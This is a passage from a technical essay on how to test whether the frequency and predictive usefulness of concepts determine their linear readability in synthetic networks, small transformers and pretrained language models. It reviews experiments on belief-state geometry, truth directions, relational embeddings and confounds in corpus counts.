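| Interactions are uncorrelated | Give pairs of interactions a correlation of 0.8 | The simple law fails, and the predicted subspace has to do better |
| Training minimises the loss | Stop early, add weight decay or start from larger weights | The order of readability changes |

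The size of each change matters because the researcher wants to know how far an assumption can be violated before the ranking fails. For example, when score changes are three times as large, missing the rarest of the four interactions with a product of 8 increases the loss about 24% less than missing the most common one. Neighbouring products on the grid differ by a factor of two, so the ranking should mostly hold. At ten times the original size, missing the rarest increases the loss only a quarter as much as missing the most common, which is equivalent to moving it down two levels in the grid. Large scores also favour superposition, because when scores are small, the softmax is almost linear and can't filter out interference as the ReLU does in the toy model.

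## Testing the prediction in small transformers trained from scratch

A small transformer receives only a sequence of tokens, whereas the synthetic networks in the 16-interaction experiment received precomputed interactions or a fixed list of bits. The transformer has to learn which combinations matter, move information between positions through attention and spread the computation over several layers. The researcher still writes the process that generates the tokens, so they can calculate the ideal predictions exactly.

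### The procedure

The process should be small enough that the researcher can enumerate every context. With a vocabulary of three tokens and contexts of eight tokens, for example, there are 6,561 contexts, and the researcher can calculate the next-token probabilities after each one. The logarithms of these probabilities are the ideal scores. Before any training, the researcher regresses the scores on the dictionary of interactions to get W, computes S and an average F from the contexts, and uses the singular value decomposition to get the predicted directions.

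The researcher then trains perhaps ten networks with different random seeds and saves copies of each, called checkpoints, at different stages of training. The researcher tests every layer at every checkpoint with a separate probe, and does the same for untrained copies. At least one layer must be narrow enough that the network has to discard some interactions.

The last step is to change the frequency or usefulness of one concept in the data and train again. The concept's definition stays the same, so it is as hard to compute as before. The commonness-times-usefulness law passes this test if the concept's readability changes as predicted.

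*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* reports that its predicted directions were the most readable in trained transformers too. In the controlled settings, they were also the most effective and selective for steering. Work on related predictions shows how much this kind of result depends on the baselines and on what counts as useful.

### Features that don't help with the next token

The law, as derived earlier, counts an interaction as useful only if it helps to predict the next token. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, study features that an optimal predictor of the next token could do without. They separate three routes by which training can produce a feature at a given position:

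- **Direct learning:** the error on the next token changes the representation.
- **Pre-caching:** later positions read the representation through attention, so their errors change it too.
- **Circuit sharing:** the same weights run at every position, so a feature that is useful at one position also appears at others.

"Myopic" training blocks pre-caching by preventing errors at later positions from changing earlier representations. "Untied" training limits circuit sharing by using separate weights for the early and late parts of the sequence.

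In one task, each sequence began with ten random tokens and continued with ten copies of the most frequent one. The running majority does not help predict the next token during the first half, but probes could still read it there from two-layer transformers. Across ten seeds, it was least readable with both routes blocked, and restoring either one made it more readable. A second task required two attention layers to work together, and myopic networks could not learn it.

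For Othello, Rofin and colleagues predicted that a square would be more readable if it was useful, meaning that flipping its disc would change the set of legal moves. Useful squares were more readable, and the gap grew with depth. They then repeated the training run with the same seed and data order, and measured how far direct learning, pre-caching and circuit sharing had each pushed the network towards the directions their probes had found. The 95% interval for direct learning was 2.85 to 12.38 for useful squares and −4.69 to 2.74 for useless ones. For useless squares, the intervals for pre-caching (0.55 to 3.05) and circuit sharing (2.93 to 9.91) were both above zero.

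The gap between squares was a real prediction, but the directions came from the finished network, so the measurements only explain how that network developed. The Othello result also comes from only one seed. The toy-task baselines, which were networks trained with routes blocked, are stronger evidence because blocking a route changes the cause directly.

A definition of usefulness limited to the next token is therefore too narrow. A better one for an interaction at position t would be

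usefulness = Σ (extra loss on token t + k without the interaction),

summed over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. This covers pre-caching. Circuit sharing also requires averaging over positions, since a feature can appear where it helps with no token at all.

How much pre-caching matters depends on the concept. Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on simple children's stories with ten seeds. Myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles scored about the same as with ordinary training. Of the features they tested, only a token's position in the original story seemed to depend on pre-caching.

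### Predicting an exact shape

Belief states take the broader definition to its limit by including everything that helps to predict any future token. They come from hidden Markov models, processes that move between hidden states at random and emit tokens along the way. An ideal observer cannot see the state but can keep a probability for each one. If b is the list of these probabilities, seeing token x changes it to

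b′ = b Tₓ / (sum of the entries of b Tₓ),

where the table Tₓ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state while emitting x.

The process Mess3 has three states and three tokens. At each step, the state stays the same with probability 0.9, and the process emits that state's own token with probability 0.85. The observer starts with probabilities of (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) for the three states. Seeing A changes these to (0.85, 0.075, 0.075), and seeing B next changes them to (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). Because the three probabilities sum to 1, they can be plotted as a point in a triangle, and the points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

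In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted that a linear map would recover this fractal from a transformer's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds. They trained a four-layer transformer with 64 dimensions on Mess3, then fitted the map by ordinary regression. The map reproduced the fractal closely, though it has only 195 adjustable numbers, too few to memorise the beliefs for tens of thousands of sequences.

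Three sensible controls support the result. The map still fit well when it was found using 20% of the data and tested on the other 80%. Shuffling the beliefs among the sequences collapsed the fractal to a point. The fractal also emerged gradually over the training checkpoints, so it did not come from the initial weights.

But results on Mess3 can't show whether a network represents belief states or just next-token predictions, because each belief state in Mess3 gives different next-token probabilities. So Shai and colleagues also used a process that emits two random bits and then their XOR. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token probabilities. No single layer represented the belief states linearly, but the regression worked when the researchers concatenated the representations from all layers. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between belief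 states with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities.

The theory explains why the final layer may lose distinctions that no longer matter, but it did not predict that the beliefs would be spread over all the layers. This result needs an untrained baseline more than the first one does, because combining the activations from every layer gives a probe more random features to work with. Linearity was also not inevitable, since Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the XOR task perfectly without representing beliefs linearly.

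### When the untrained network fits as well

Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, ran that baseline on a different process with four states and six tokens. The states were easy, medium or hard to infer from the tokens. Two-layer transformers, with five seeds per level, all came within about 0.02 nats of the best possible loss. The errors below are KL divergences from the true values:

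| Measure | Network or input | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief probe, R² | Trained | 0.925 | 0.849 | 0.777 |
| Belief probe, error | Trained | 0.0291 | 0.0246 | 0.0029 |
| | Untrained | 0.0319 | 0.0247 | 0.0029 |
| | Last four tokens only | 0.0272 | 0.0114 | 0.0004 |
| Transition error | Trained | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.360 |
| | Untrained | 0.120 | 0.271 | 0.350 |

The untrained transformers and a probe given only the last four tokens did about as well as the trained transformers, so the R² of 0.925 is not strong evidence for the theory. Beliefs in this process probably depend mostly on recent tokens, which untrained layers pass along.

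The transition error comes from a harder test. Abdullah X sorted the representations into four clusters, measured how often the network moved from one cluster to another, and compared these rates with the true transition probabilities. Training clearly reduced the error only at the medium level, where it did so in every seed. At the hard level, even randomly assigned states had an error of 0.359.

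The evidence from the original Mess3 network is stronger, because its early checkpoints fitted worse than its final one. But Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found a different problem when they probed it again. The probe that recovered beliefs more accurately was worse for changing them. Unpenalised regression recovered beliefs with a mean squared error of 0.00009, compared with 0.004 for ridge regression. They then used each probe's directions to change the represented belief and compared the network's output with the correct prediction for the new belief. The error was 0.214 for the unpenalised probe and 0.002 for the ridge probe.

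The unpenalised probe had relied on directions with a variance of about 10⁻⁸, which barely affect the output. So the network does represent and use beliefs, but the most accurate linear map doesn't show which directions it uses. Whitening representations, as advised earlier, is right for measuring what a probe can read but not for finding what the network uses. Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty using the intervention results, so its success on those interventions was fitted rather than predicted.

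### When only one layer fits

A theory can sometimes explain why one part of a network matches its prediction and another doesn't. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) found the belief fractal at the end of one-layer transformers trained on Mess3, but a different fractal immediately after attention.

Belief updating multiplies and rescales at every step, but attention can only add up contributions from earlier tokens. Piotrowski and colleagues therefore replaced the exact update with a sum, in which each token shifts the starting belief by the amount it would if it were the only token seen. If the state moves to each of the other two states with probability m, a token's influence is multiplied by 1 − 3m at each step. In the example above, m is 0.05, so this factor is 0.85. For A followed by B,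 the sum gives (0.51, 0.63, −0.14), while the exact update gives (0.36, 0.59, 0.05).

A negative probability is impossible, so the rest of the layer has to correct it. The formula closely matched the attention weights, the vectors that attention adds and the shape of the intermediate fractal. Piotrowski and colleagues present the formula as an explanation of a shape that nobody had expected, so its match to that shape is weaker evidence than a match predicted in advance. But the formula now predicts which shape should appear at which point in the layer for any new Mess3 process.

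### Ten dimensions or 242

The clearest advance prediction is about the number of dimensions. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent hidden processes in parallel and combined their outputs into one of 432 tokens. Each process has three hidden states, so beliefs about it vary in two dimensions. A network therefore needs 10 dimensions to track the processes separately, but 3⁵ − 1 = 242 to track every combination of hidden states. The additional 232 dimensions are for interactions, which are products of beliefs about different processes.

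A trained transformer with 120 dimensions had 95% of its variance in 11 of them, compared with about 100 at the start of training. Tracking every combination would have needed 135. Results were similar with 480 dimensions, so lack of room doesn't explain why the model used so few. The subspaces for different processes also became nearly orthogonal, with much less overlap than in an ensemble of untrained networks.

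The commonness-times-usefulness law leads to the same expectation. Each token's probability is a product of five probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per process. Products of beliefs about different processes don't affect the ideal scores, so their usefulness is zero.

Shai and colleagues then gave each token in the data a probability ε of being replaced by a random one. With this noise, the logarithm no longer splits into separate terms, and the interactions become useful. When ε was small, the networks stayed near 10 dimensions. When ε was larger, they shrank to about 10 within a few hundred training steps and expanded only later.

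They attribute the early stage to a built-in preference for separate factors. Another explanation is that training learns the strongest directions first, as in the word-vector model of Karkada and colleagues. Making one interaction more useful than the separate beliefs would distinguish the two explanations, because a preference for factors should still delay that interaction. The count of dimensions is based on variance, so a linear probe might read interactions that the count misses.

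### Changing one property of the data

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) brought this kind of test closer to language. Jerpelea used the language model Gemma-2-2B to generate 400,000 short documents, steering it along one of eight unrelated directions at a time. The active direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next, and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone.

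A linear probe recovered the ideal observer's beliefs about the active direction with an R² of 0.49. A control transformer was trained on text in which each direction appeared as often and for as long, but was equally likely to be followed by any of the other seven. A probe on the control reached 0.41 on the same test documents. So most of the readability came from exposure to the eight directions, and only about 0.08 of the R² came from the order in which they followed one another.

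The average representations of the eight directions also formed a ring in the right order, but this was partly an artefact. Just after a switch, the representation still carries traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour. When Jerpelea used only tokens before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the two main components. A search for a ring in any plane then ranked the true order first out of 2,520 possible orders, but it did not stand out in the controls. Jerpelea ran this search after the simpler test had failed and had only one transformer of each kind, so the ring needs replication.

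### A linear direction for truth

Many language models have a direction that separates true statements from false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this direction arises because false statements occur together. In 2,913 news articles, two events from the same article were both certainly false about twice as often as chance would predict.

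Their training sequences contain two subject–attribute pairs, such as "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that can tell whether the first pair is true knows whether to trust its memory for the second. With many possible attributes, this lowers the loss on the last token by

−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ),

which is 0.69 nats at ρ = 0.5, 0.056 at 0.99 and 0 at 1.

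They worked out the mechanism in a one-layer transformer with fixed embeddings. Attention adds stored vectors for the subject and the attribute, which largely cancel if the two match. Suppose a matching (true) pair leaves only a fixed component of size 1, while a false pair leaves the same component plus four other entries of size 1 that depend on the pair. Because the fixed component is the same in both cases and the other entries vary from pair to pair, no single weighted sum separates true from false. Layer normalisation then divides each representation by its length, which is 1 for the true pair and √5 for the false one. The fixed component stays at 1 for the true pair but shrinks to about 0.45 for the false one, so a linear probe can tell them apart.

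Ravfogel and colleagues tested this in transformers with all weights trained, using 512 subjects, ρ = 0.99 and five seeds. They fitted logistic probes on equal numbers of true and false sequences. As the mechanism predicts, the probes did no better than chance on the input embeddings or just before normalisation, but succeeded after it. Comparing results before and after normalisation identifies the step that makes truth readable more precisely than a comparison with an untrained copy would.

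The network memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500. A researcher who stopped training at 5,000 would therefore have found no linear direction for truth. Small transformers trained on short English statements also memorised the facts before truth became linearly readable.

Raising ρ delayed the second stage. The direction still appeared at ρ = 0.999 but not at ρ = 1, where it does not help prediction. The simplified model wrongly predicted that it would appear at ρ = 1 too. The trained networks learned to ignore the first pair, but the simplified model could not because its attention was fixed.

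These results partly support the law. When false statements were rarer, truth took longer to learn but did not end up less readable, as one would expect without a narrow bottleneck. Changing ρ also changes both how common false statements are and how useful it is to track truth. A cleaner experiment would keep 10% of statements false and vary how often the second pair copies the first pair's truth value instead of drawing its own. Knowing the first pair's truth value would then be worth 0.33 nats if the second pair always copies it, 0.08 nats if it copies half the time, and nothing if it never does.

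### When seeds disagree

Four of the five three-layer truth networks, each trained from a different seed, marked the first attribute as true or false in an early layer and then copied the result to the next position. Other runs used the one-layer strategy, which can leave truth readable only at the later position. A probe on the first attribute alone would then detect truth in some networks but not others, although all of them use it.

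The researcher should therefore compare each seed's best score across layers and positions before concluding that the seeds disagree, and should search the untrained copies in the same way. The trained networks may still keep different concepts even when the predicted ranking has a clear gap. If they do, and their losses are equally low, the theory is missing a relevant factor.

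## Testing the prediction in pretrained language models

Researchers can't calculate how common or how useful an interaction is in a pretrained language model, so they have to estimate both. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* reports that the directions it predicted were the most readable in pretrained models too. But the most detailed evidence comes from studies of frequency, which is only one of the two factors in the commonness-times-usefulness law.

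### Counting concepts in a corpus

Researchers need the training text to estimate how common a fact is in it, so they mostly use models whose training text is public. OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on Dolma, and GPT-J, an older open model, was trained on the Pile. To estimate how often the text states that Paris is the capital of France, researchers usually just count how often "France" and "Paris" occur together.

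The number of times two words appear together depends on the span of text used for counting. Models train on blocks of fixed length, which often split documents. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted pairs within the blocks OLMo trained on. These counts were only about 6% lower than counts within whole documents. But both methods count two words as appearing together even when they are hundreds of words apart. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) counts within sentences and splits any sentence longer than 20 words, because some of the training text runs for hundreds of words without punctuation.

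Names cause other errors. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) count mentions of a country under all its names, such as "U.S.A." and "United States". In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) search for only one spelling, so they miss some mentions. Even a correct count can mislead if the model confuses two people. Rohweder and colleagues found that OLMo-3-7B associates the actor Barry Sobel with "Israel" and "Holocaust", apparently because it confuses him with Henry Sobel, a Brazilian rabbi.

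A pair of words can also be a poor proxy for a concept. Merullo and colleagues point out that "researching history" and "historian" appear together in only some of the passages that explain what a historian is.

Finally, counts measure frequency, whereas the law measures commonness by variance. For rare concepts the two are almost proportional, so counts give the right order. Among concepts that occur in more than half of all inputs, counts give the reverse order.

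### Measuring usefulness by hiding a concept

The usual way to estimate usefulness is to hide a concept from the model and measure how much the loss rises. One can do this in the text, for example by replacing "France" with "this country" in "The capital of France is". *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) uses a similar measure, comparing a word's loss in a context with a matching cue to its loss in a control context. In transformers, how often the cue and word had occurred together explained the early improvements but not the later ones, so co-occurrence counts are a poor substitute for a measure of usefulness.

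Editing the text introduces its own errors. The edited sentence may be less natural, which raises the loss for unrelated reasons, so the researcher should also hide irrelevant phrases of the same length for comparison. Other words may reveal the concept. If the text also mentions the Eiffel Tower, for example, hiding "France" will raise the loss only slightly.

The other method removes the concept by subtracting the representation's projection onto the direction that a probe found. This can make the test circular. If the probe finds no good direction, the subtraction barely changes the loss, so unreadable concepts would automatically get low usefulness scores and the law would seem to hold. Editing the text can have a milder form of the same problem, since hiding a concept that the model never learned doesn't raise its loss. Estimating usefulness with a different, stronger model reduces this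 risk.

A researcher can also easily count a concept's commonness twice. Under the quadratic approximation, hiding a concept raises the average loss by half the product of its variance and its usefulness. Suppose a concept occurs in 1% of inputs and has a usefulness of 0.5. Hiding it raises the loss by about 0.245 on the inputs where it occurs, but by only about 0.0025 on average over all inputs. The average over all inputs already includes commonness, so the researcher should rank concepts by it directly. Only an increase measured on the inputs where the concept occurs needs to be multiplied by the variance.

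### Fitting a linear map to a relation

The main evidence on frequency concerns relations, such as the one between musicians and their instruments. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how a model gets from a subject to its answer, for example from "Miles Davis plays the" to "trumpet". Let s be the representation of the subject's last token at a middle layer, and let o be the last-layer representation from which the model predicts the answer. The layers in between compute a complicated function, o = F(s). Near a known example sᵢ, this function is approximately

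F(s) ≈ F(sᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ),

where the matrix Jᵢ, the Jacobian, describes how F transforms a small change in s. Averaging over eight examples gives one linear map for the whole relation, called a linear relational embedding:

o ≈ βWs + b, where W = average of Jᵢ and b = average of [F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ].

The constant β is there because W alone underestimates how much o changes.

Hernandez and colleagues measure the map's faithfulness, which is how often it gives the same answer as the model for new subjects, and its causality, which is how often it can be used in reverse to change the model's answer. To make the model answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, they take the answer representation o′ for a guitarist and add W⁻¹(o′ − o) to s, where W⁻¹ is an approximate inverse that keeps only the largest singular values of W. The edit succeeds if the model's top answer becomes "guitar".

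Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations in GPT-J, using only facts that the model got right. Faithfulness was over 60% for almost half of the relations, but it was still low for some, such as companies and their CEOs.

### Frequency and linear relations

Merullo and colleagues tested whether frequency explains these differences. They used 24 of the 25 factual relations in the same dataset, leaving out landmarks and their continents because 74% of the answers were Antarctica. They counted the subjects and objects in the training text (10,488 different terms) and fitted a map for each relation in OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B and GPT-J. They repeated this for the OLMo models at eight checkpoints, ranging from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. They relied mainly on causality because faithfulness can be high when a model gives the same answer to everything, as models often do early in training.

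Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subjects and objects occurred together, 0.66 with the frequency of the subjects alone, and 0.59 with that of the objects alone. With only 24 relations, the 95% interval is roughly 0.62 to 0.92 for co-occurrence and 0.35 to 0.84 for subject frequency, so the advantage of co-occurrence is uncertain.

Causality was consistently above 0.9 once the average pair in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Relations that passed this threshold early in training already had good maps at that point. This matters because counts and training time rise together, so comparing finished models could not separate their effects. The thresholds may fall as models get larger, but three models are too few to tell.

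Merullo and colleagues also tested the prediction in reverse. They trained a regression on OLMo-7B to estimate a term's frequency from the quality of the maps, then applied it to GPT-J. For objects, 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 42% for a regression on the model's own probabilities and 31% for always guessing the average. The results were weaker for co-occurrence. When a regression was trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo, 68% of its estimates were right, compared with 67% for guessing the average.

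Models usually answer more accurately when a relation is more linear. The clearest exception is the relation between stars and their constellations, where OLMo-7B answered 84% of the questions correctly but causality was only 44%. The average star and constellation had occurred together only about 21 times, so the poor linear map is consistent with the prediction based on frequency. The model may be able to answer without having seen the two names together, because some star names contain an abbreviation of the constellation, such as "rho01 Cnc" for Cancer.

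### What the frequency result leaves open

These experiments test for linear maps between two representations, not for whether a concept is linearly readable. A probe tests readability by checking whether some weighted sum of the components of s separates trumpeters from guitarists. A linear relational embedding instead tests whether the model's own computation from s to "trumpet" is nearly linear. A relation could pass the probe's test and fail this one if the model applies a nonlinear computation to a perfectly linear code.

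The result is also correlational, and Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim because that would require pretraining the models again on altered text. For eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit, the correlation was only 0.42.

Nor did they vary usefulness, though their best predictor may partly include it. The number of times that a subject and object occur together is

count(subject and object) = count(subject) × share of the subject's mentions that include the object.

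The second factor is a crude measure of how well the subject predicts the object. Under the law, we would therefore also expect co-occurrence to beat subject frequency, but the same result could arise even if usefulness played no role.

Rohweder and colleagues report the factors separately for 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B. They used document counts and correlated the relations' ranks on each measure with their ranks on faithfulness:

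| Predictor | Correlation with faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Subject frequency | 0.14 |
| Share of the subject's documents that include the object | 0.45 |
| Co-occurrence | 0.46 |
| Object frequency | 0.57 |
| Entity lens | 0.74 |

Multiplying subject frequency by the share hardly improves on the share alone, and object frequency does better than either. This is weak support for a product rule, but it doesn't refute Merullo and colleagues, because the model, relations, counting method and measure of linearity were all different.

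The best predictor, the entity lens, uses no information about the relation. Rohweder and colleagues put each subject into the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and used Jacobians averaged over entities of the same type to rank words by how strongly the subject's representation favours them. They then checked how highly the model's answer ranked when it was asked about the relation. Relations had better maps when the answer ranked higher. This suggests that a relation's linearity depends largely on what the model stores about its subjects. A fact that often appears right after a name in text would be both prominent and useful, but the lens can't show whether usefulness is the cause.

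### Readability before fine-tuning

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, October 2026) does use linear probes. Mehri and Schütze ask which of a model's facts help it learn new ones. They take a known relation, such as places and their continents, and replace each answer with a random animal, so Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tune the model on some of the places without revealing the rule, then test it on the others. If the model can build on what it knows about continents, then after learning that the emblem of Paris shows a crab, it should choose "crab" for Munich too.

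They compute their measure of readability, called pre-linearity, from the model before fine-tuning. They take the representation of the subject's last token, reduce it to its 16 largest principal components, whiten these and fit a linear classifier for the original answers, using the same regularization penalty for every model and relation. They use ten-fold cross-validation, so the prediction for each subject comes from a classifier that was not trained on it, and they choose the layer by a second round of cross-validation inside each training set. Pre-linearity is the accuracy averaged over answers, minus the accuracy of always giving the most frequent answer.

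Across 70 relations, pre-linearity had a correlation of between 0.87 and 0.92 with accuracy on the held-out subjects in each of eleven models. The models ranged from 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. Mehri and Schütze then checked four simpler explanations:

| Controlling for | Correlation between pre-linearity and generalization |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.87–0.92 |
| How well the model recalls the original facts | 0.79–0.86 |
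| Number of possible answers | 0.77–0.88 |
| Number of training subjects | 0.82–0.89 |
| How often the subjects occur in Dolma | 0.85–0.91 |
| All four | 0.70–0.82 |

The correlation between recall and generalization was 0.63 to 0.74, and fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 after controlling for pre-linearity. The errors were also related to the probe's answers. If a fine-tuned model gave Munich the animal for Asia, for example, "Asia" was often among the probe's top answers for Munich. The probe's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when the wrong answers were shuffled among subjects. The model's own top three answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

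This is strong evidence that linear readability matters for later learning, but only indirect evidence about where readability comes from, because readability is the predictor here and would be the outcome in a test of the law. Controlling for subject frequency changes little, so the frequency of names can't explain why readable relations generalize better. But the study didn't control for co-occurrence, which had the higher correlation with linearity in both studies of linear maps.

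The probe also uses only the 16 directions in which the representation varies most, so it underestimates how readable concepts stored in other directions are. Fine-tuning may also favour high-variance directions, in which case part of the correlation would come from variance rather than readability. Repeating the analysis with 64 or 256 directions would test this.

### The last layer and the middle layers

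The derivation of the law and the theorems of Jiang and colleagues cover only the last layer, but linear structure is usually clearest in the middle layers. Rohweder and colleagues got the best map for 15 of their 28 relations at layer 17, about halfway through OLMo-3-7B. According to Lee and colleagues, probing and steering for sentiment work best in the middle layers and get worse in later ones, while the readability of dates and places stops improving about halfway through. They list the reason as an open problem.

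For some relations, a linear map can connect the two. A token with vector u gets the score u · o. If o ≈ Ws + b, with β included in W, then

u · o ≈ (Wᵀu) · s + u · b.

Researchers can therefore use the vector Wᵀu as a probe for that token at the middle layer without training one there. If the map is faithful, a prediction about the last layer implies one about the middle layer. Researchers can also replace J with W in the measure JᵀFJ from the derivation to estimate how much each middle-layer direction affects the model's prediction. None of this works for a relation like companies and CEOs, where the map fails.

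Without such a map, a test at a middle layer can show whether the ranking works there as an empirical rule, but it can't confirm or refute the derivation. The researcher should therefore also test the last layer. If the ranking holds only at the last layer, the derivation may be right but something else shapes the middle layers. If it holds only in the middle layers, the ranking is useful but the proposed explanation is probably wrong.

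Mehri and Schütze used cross-validation to choose the layer separately for each relation. This is reasonable for predicting generalization, but testing the law requires scoring every concept at the same layer.

### Confounds in natural text

In natural text, frequent concepts differ from rare ones in many other ways, and several of these can affect probe scores:

| Confound | How it can produce a false match | Remedy |
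|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | Concepts that people can see or touch may be easier to infer from the surrounding words, whatever their frequency | Match concepts on ratings of concreteness |
| Label quality | Databases are likely to have more gaps and errors for obscure entities | Check a sample by hand and divide scores by their ceiling |
| Token length | Tokenizers tend to split rare names into several tokens, and the probe often reads only the last | Compare names with the same number of tokens |
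| Template | One wording may suit some concepts better than others | Use several wordings and report each |
| The label itself | Frequency may predict the right answer | Balance frequency across the labels |

Chan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between a country's area and how often the OLMo-2 training text mentions it, both on logarithmic scales. A probe for "is a large country" could therefore do well by detecting frequently mentioned countries.

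Even a careful study can lack reliable labels for many of its examples. Mehri and Schütze chose 300 towns and looked up their properties in Wikidata, a public database. They found no reliable match for 50 towns, and another 43 had no recorded elevation. Leaving these towns out avoids wrong labels, but the remaining sample may overrepresent well-known places.

Most studies of relations score only the first token of an answer, which can inflate the scores. Rohweder and colleagues at first got a faithfulness of 100% for the birth years of presidents, because the first token was a space and both the model and the map predicted it. The corrected figure was 74%. Similarly, for 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to where they studied began with "University", which doesn't identify the university.

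### Matching, controls and new models

Probing different properties of the same subjects can remove several confounds at once. Mehri and Schütze did this with their towns, which have labels for region, national language, latitude, longitude, elevation and population. The town names are largely the same for each property, so their frequency and token length can't explain why one property is more readable than another. To test the law, a researcher would also estimate how common and how useful each property is before fitting the probes. Pairs of properties that are similarly common but differ in usefulness would be the most informative.

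Where matching is impossible, partial correlation estimates how two quantities vary together once a third is held constant. If x is the predicted ranking, y is readability and z is frequency, the partial correlation is

(r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)].

For example, if x and y correlate at 0.6 and each correlates with frequency at 0.7, the partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.49) / 0.51, or about 0.22. Most of the apparent success would then be due to frequency.

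This correction is only as good as the measurement of z. Suppose true exposure correlates at 0.8 with both x and y and fully explains the connection between them, so that r_xy = 0.64. If the researcher's counts correlate at 0.8 with true exposure, r_xz and r_yz both fall to 0.64, and the partial correlation is 0.39 when it should be zero. Counts from one corpus only roughly measure exposure for models trained on other text, so a partial correlation that survives this control may still be partly due to frequency.

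Testing a new family of models guards against choices that happen to suit one model. Rohweder and colleagues developed their lens on OLMo-3-7B, where the correlation was 0.74, but the same prompt gave only 0.34 on Qwen3-8B. They then tried other wordings, which gave values from 0.24 to 0.73, and settled on the original prompt with a line break in front, which gave 0.66. They had a technical reason for the line break, but after this search Qwen3-8B was no longer an independent test. In a stricter design, researchers would fix the prompt, layer, penalty and list of concepts on one family and report the first result on another. Even then, two families trained on much of the same web text are not fully independent.

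### Changing the frequencies

Showing that frequency or usefulness causes readability requires changing the training text, which none of these methods does. Chan and colleagues did this with models of 163 million parameters, trained from scratch on natural text plus a small number of sentences comparing two countries. In ordinary text, a few countries get most of the mentions. The models first learned to pick whichever country they had seen more often, and only later learned to compare areas. When Chan and colleagues selected text that mentions all countries about equally, the early preference for famous countries was much weaker. When they also balanced the comparison sentences, the models learned the correct comparison earliest.

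This shows that frequency affects what models do, but Chan and colleagues did not measure linear readability. Selecting different text also changed the subject matter, for example by leaving out passages on American politics and adding some on fruit in Madagascar. That change could have had its own effects.

Continuing to train an existing open model on altered text would take less compute than training a new one. A researcher could take companies that are rarely mentioned with the city of their head office and divide them at random into two groups. The first group would get extra sentences that name the company and its city, and the second would get the same number of extra sentences about the company without the city. If the frequency of these joint mentions matters, a probe for the city should improve more in the first group.

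Word order could be used to separate the effect of usefulness from that of co-occurrence. The company's name helps the model predict the city in "Acme has its head office in Leeds", but not in "Leeds is home to the head office of Acme", where the city comes first. Both sentences add one to the co-occurrence count. If only the count matters, the two versions should make the city equally readable from the company's name, but the law predicts a larger gain from the first.

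Finding no gain would be harder to interpret. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reports that the geometry of learned representations can survive large changes to co-occurrence statistics because it depends on many words together. The experiment should therefore change many pairs at once and include a dose large enough that the model clearly learns the new facts.

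## Judging what agreement across the three settings establishes

*Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* reports that the directions its theory picked out became the most linearly readable on synthetic data, in trained transformers and in pretrained language models. In the controlled settings, they were also the most effective and selective directions for steering, which means adding a direction to a representation to change the model's output.

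The abstract names no models and reports no metrics or numbers, and "most linearly readable" could describe anything from a sharp cutoff to a small difference in scores. To judge the result, a reader would need held-out scores for all the directions compared, including directions ranked by commonness alone, and scores for the same directions in untrained copies of the networks. For the pretrained models, the reader would also need to know how the study built its dictionary of interactions from natural text and which layer it treated as the bottleneck, since most layers of a large model are wide. For steering, the reader would need the step size and a definition of side effects.

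### What each setting can show

Synthetic data test the derivation. If a network receives the theory's own interactions and must compress them through a bottleneck, a failure means something is wrong with the algebra, the code or the training. A pass shows that the mathematics describes such networks, but transformers may behave differently. Small transformers test whether learning finds the predicted solution when the network has to compute the interactions itself. Pretrained models test whether the prediction matters in practice. A failure there is hard to interpret, because poor estimates of commonness and usefulness could cause it even if the theory is right.

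Each combination of results suggests a different explanation:

| Synthetic data | Small transformers | Pretrained models | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | The theory is right, or an artefact or a rival theory produces the same order |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | Natural text breaks an assumption, or the estimates from text are too poor |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | A confound such as frequency explains the match in pretrained models, or the small transformers trained too little |
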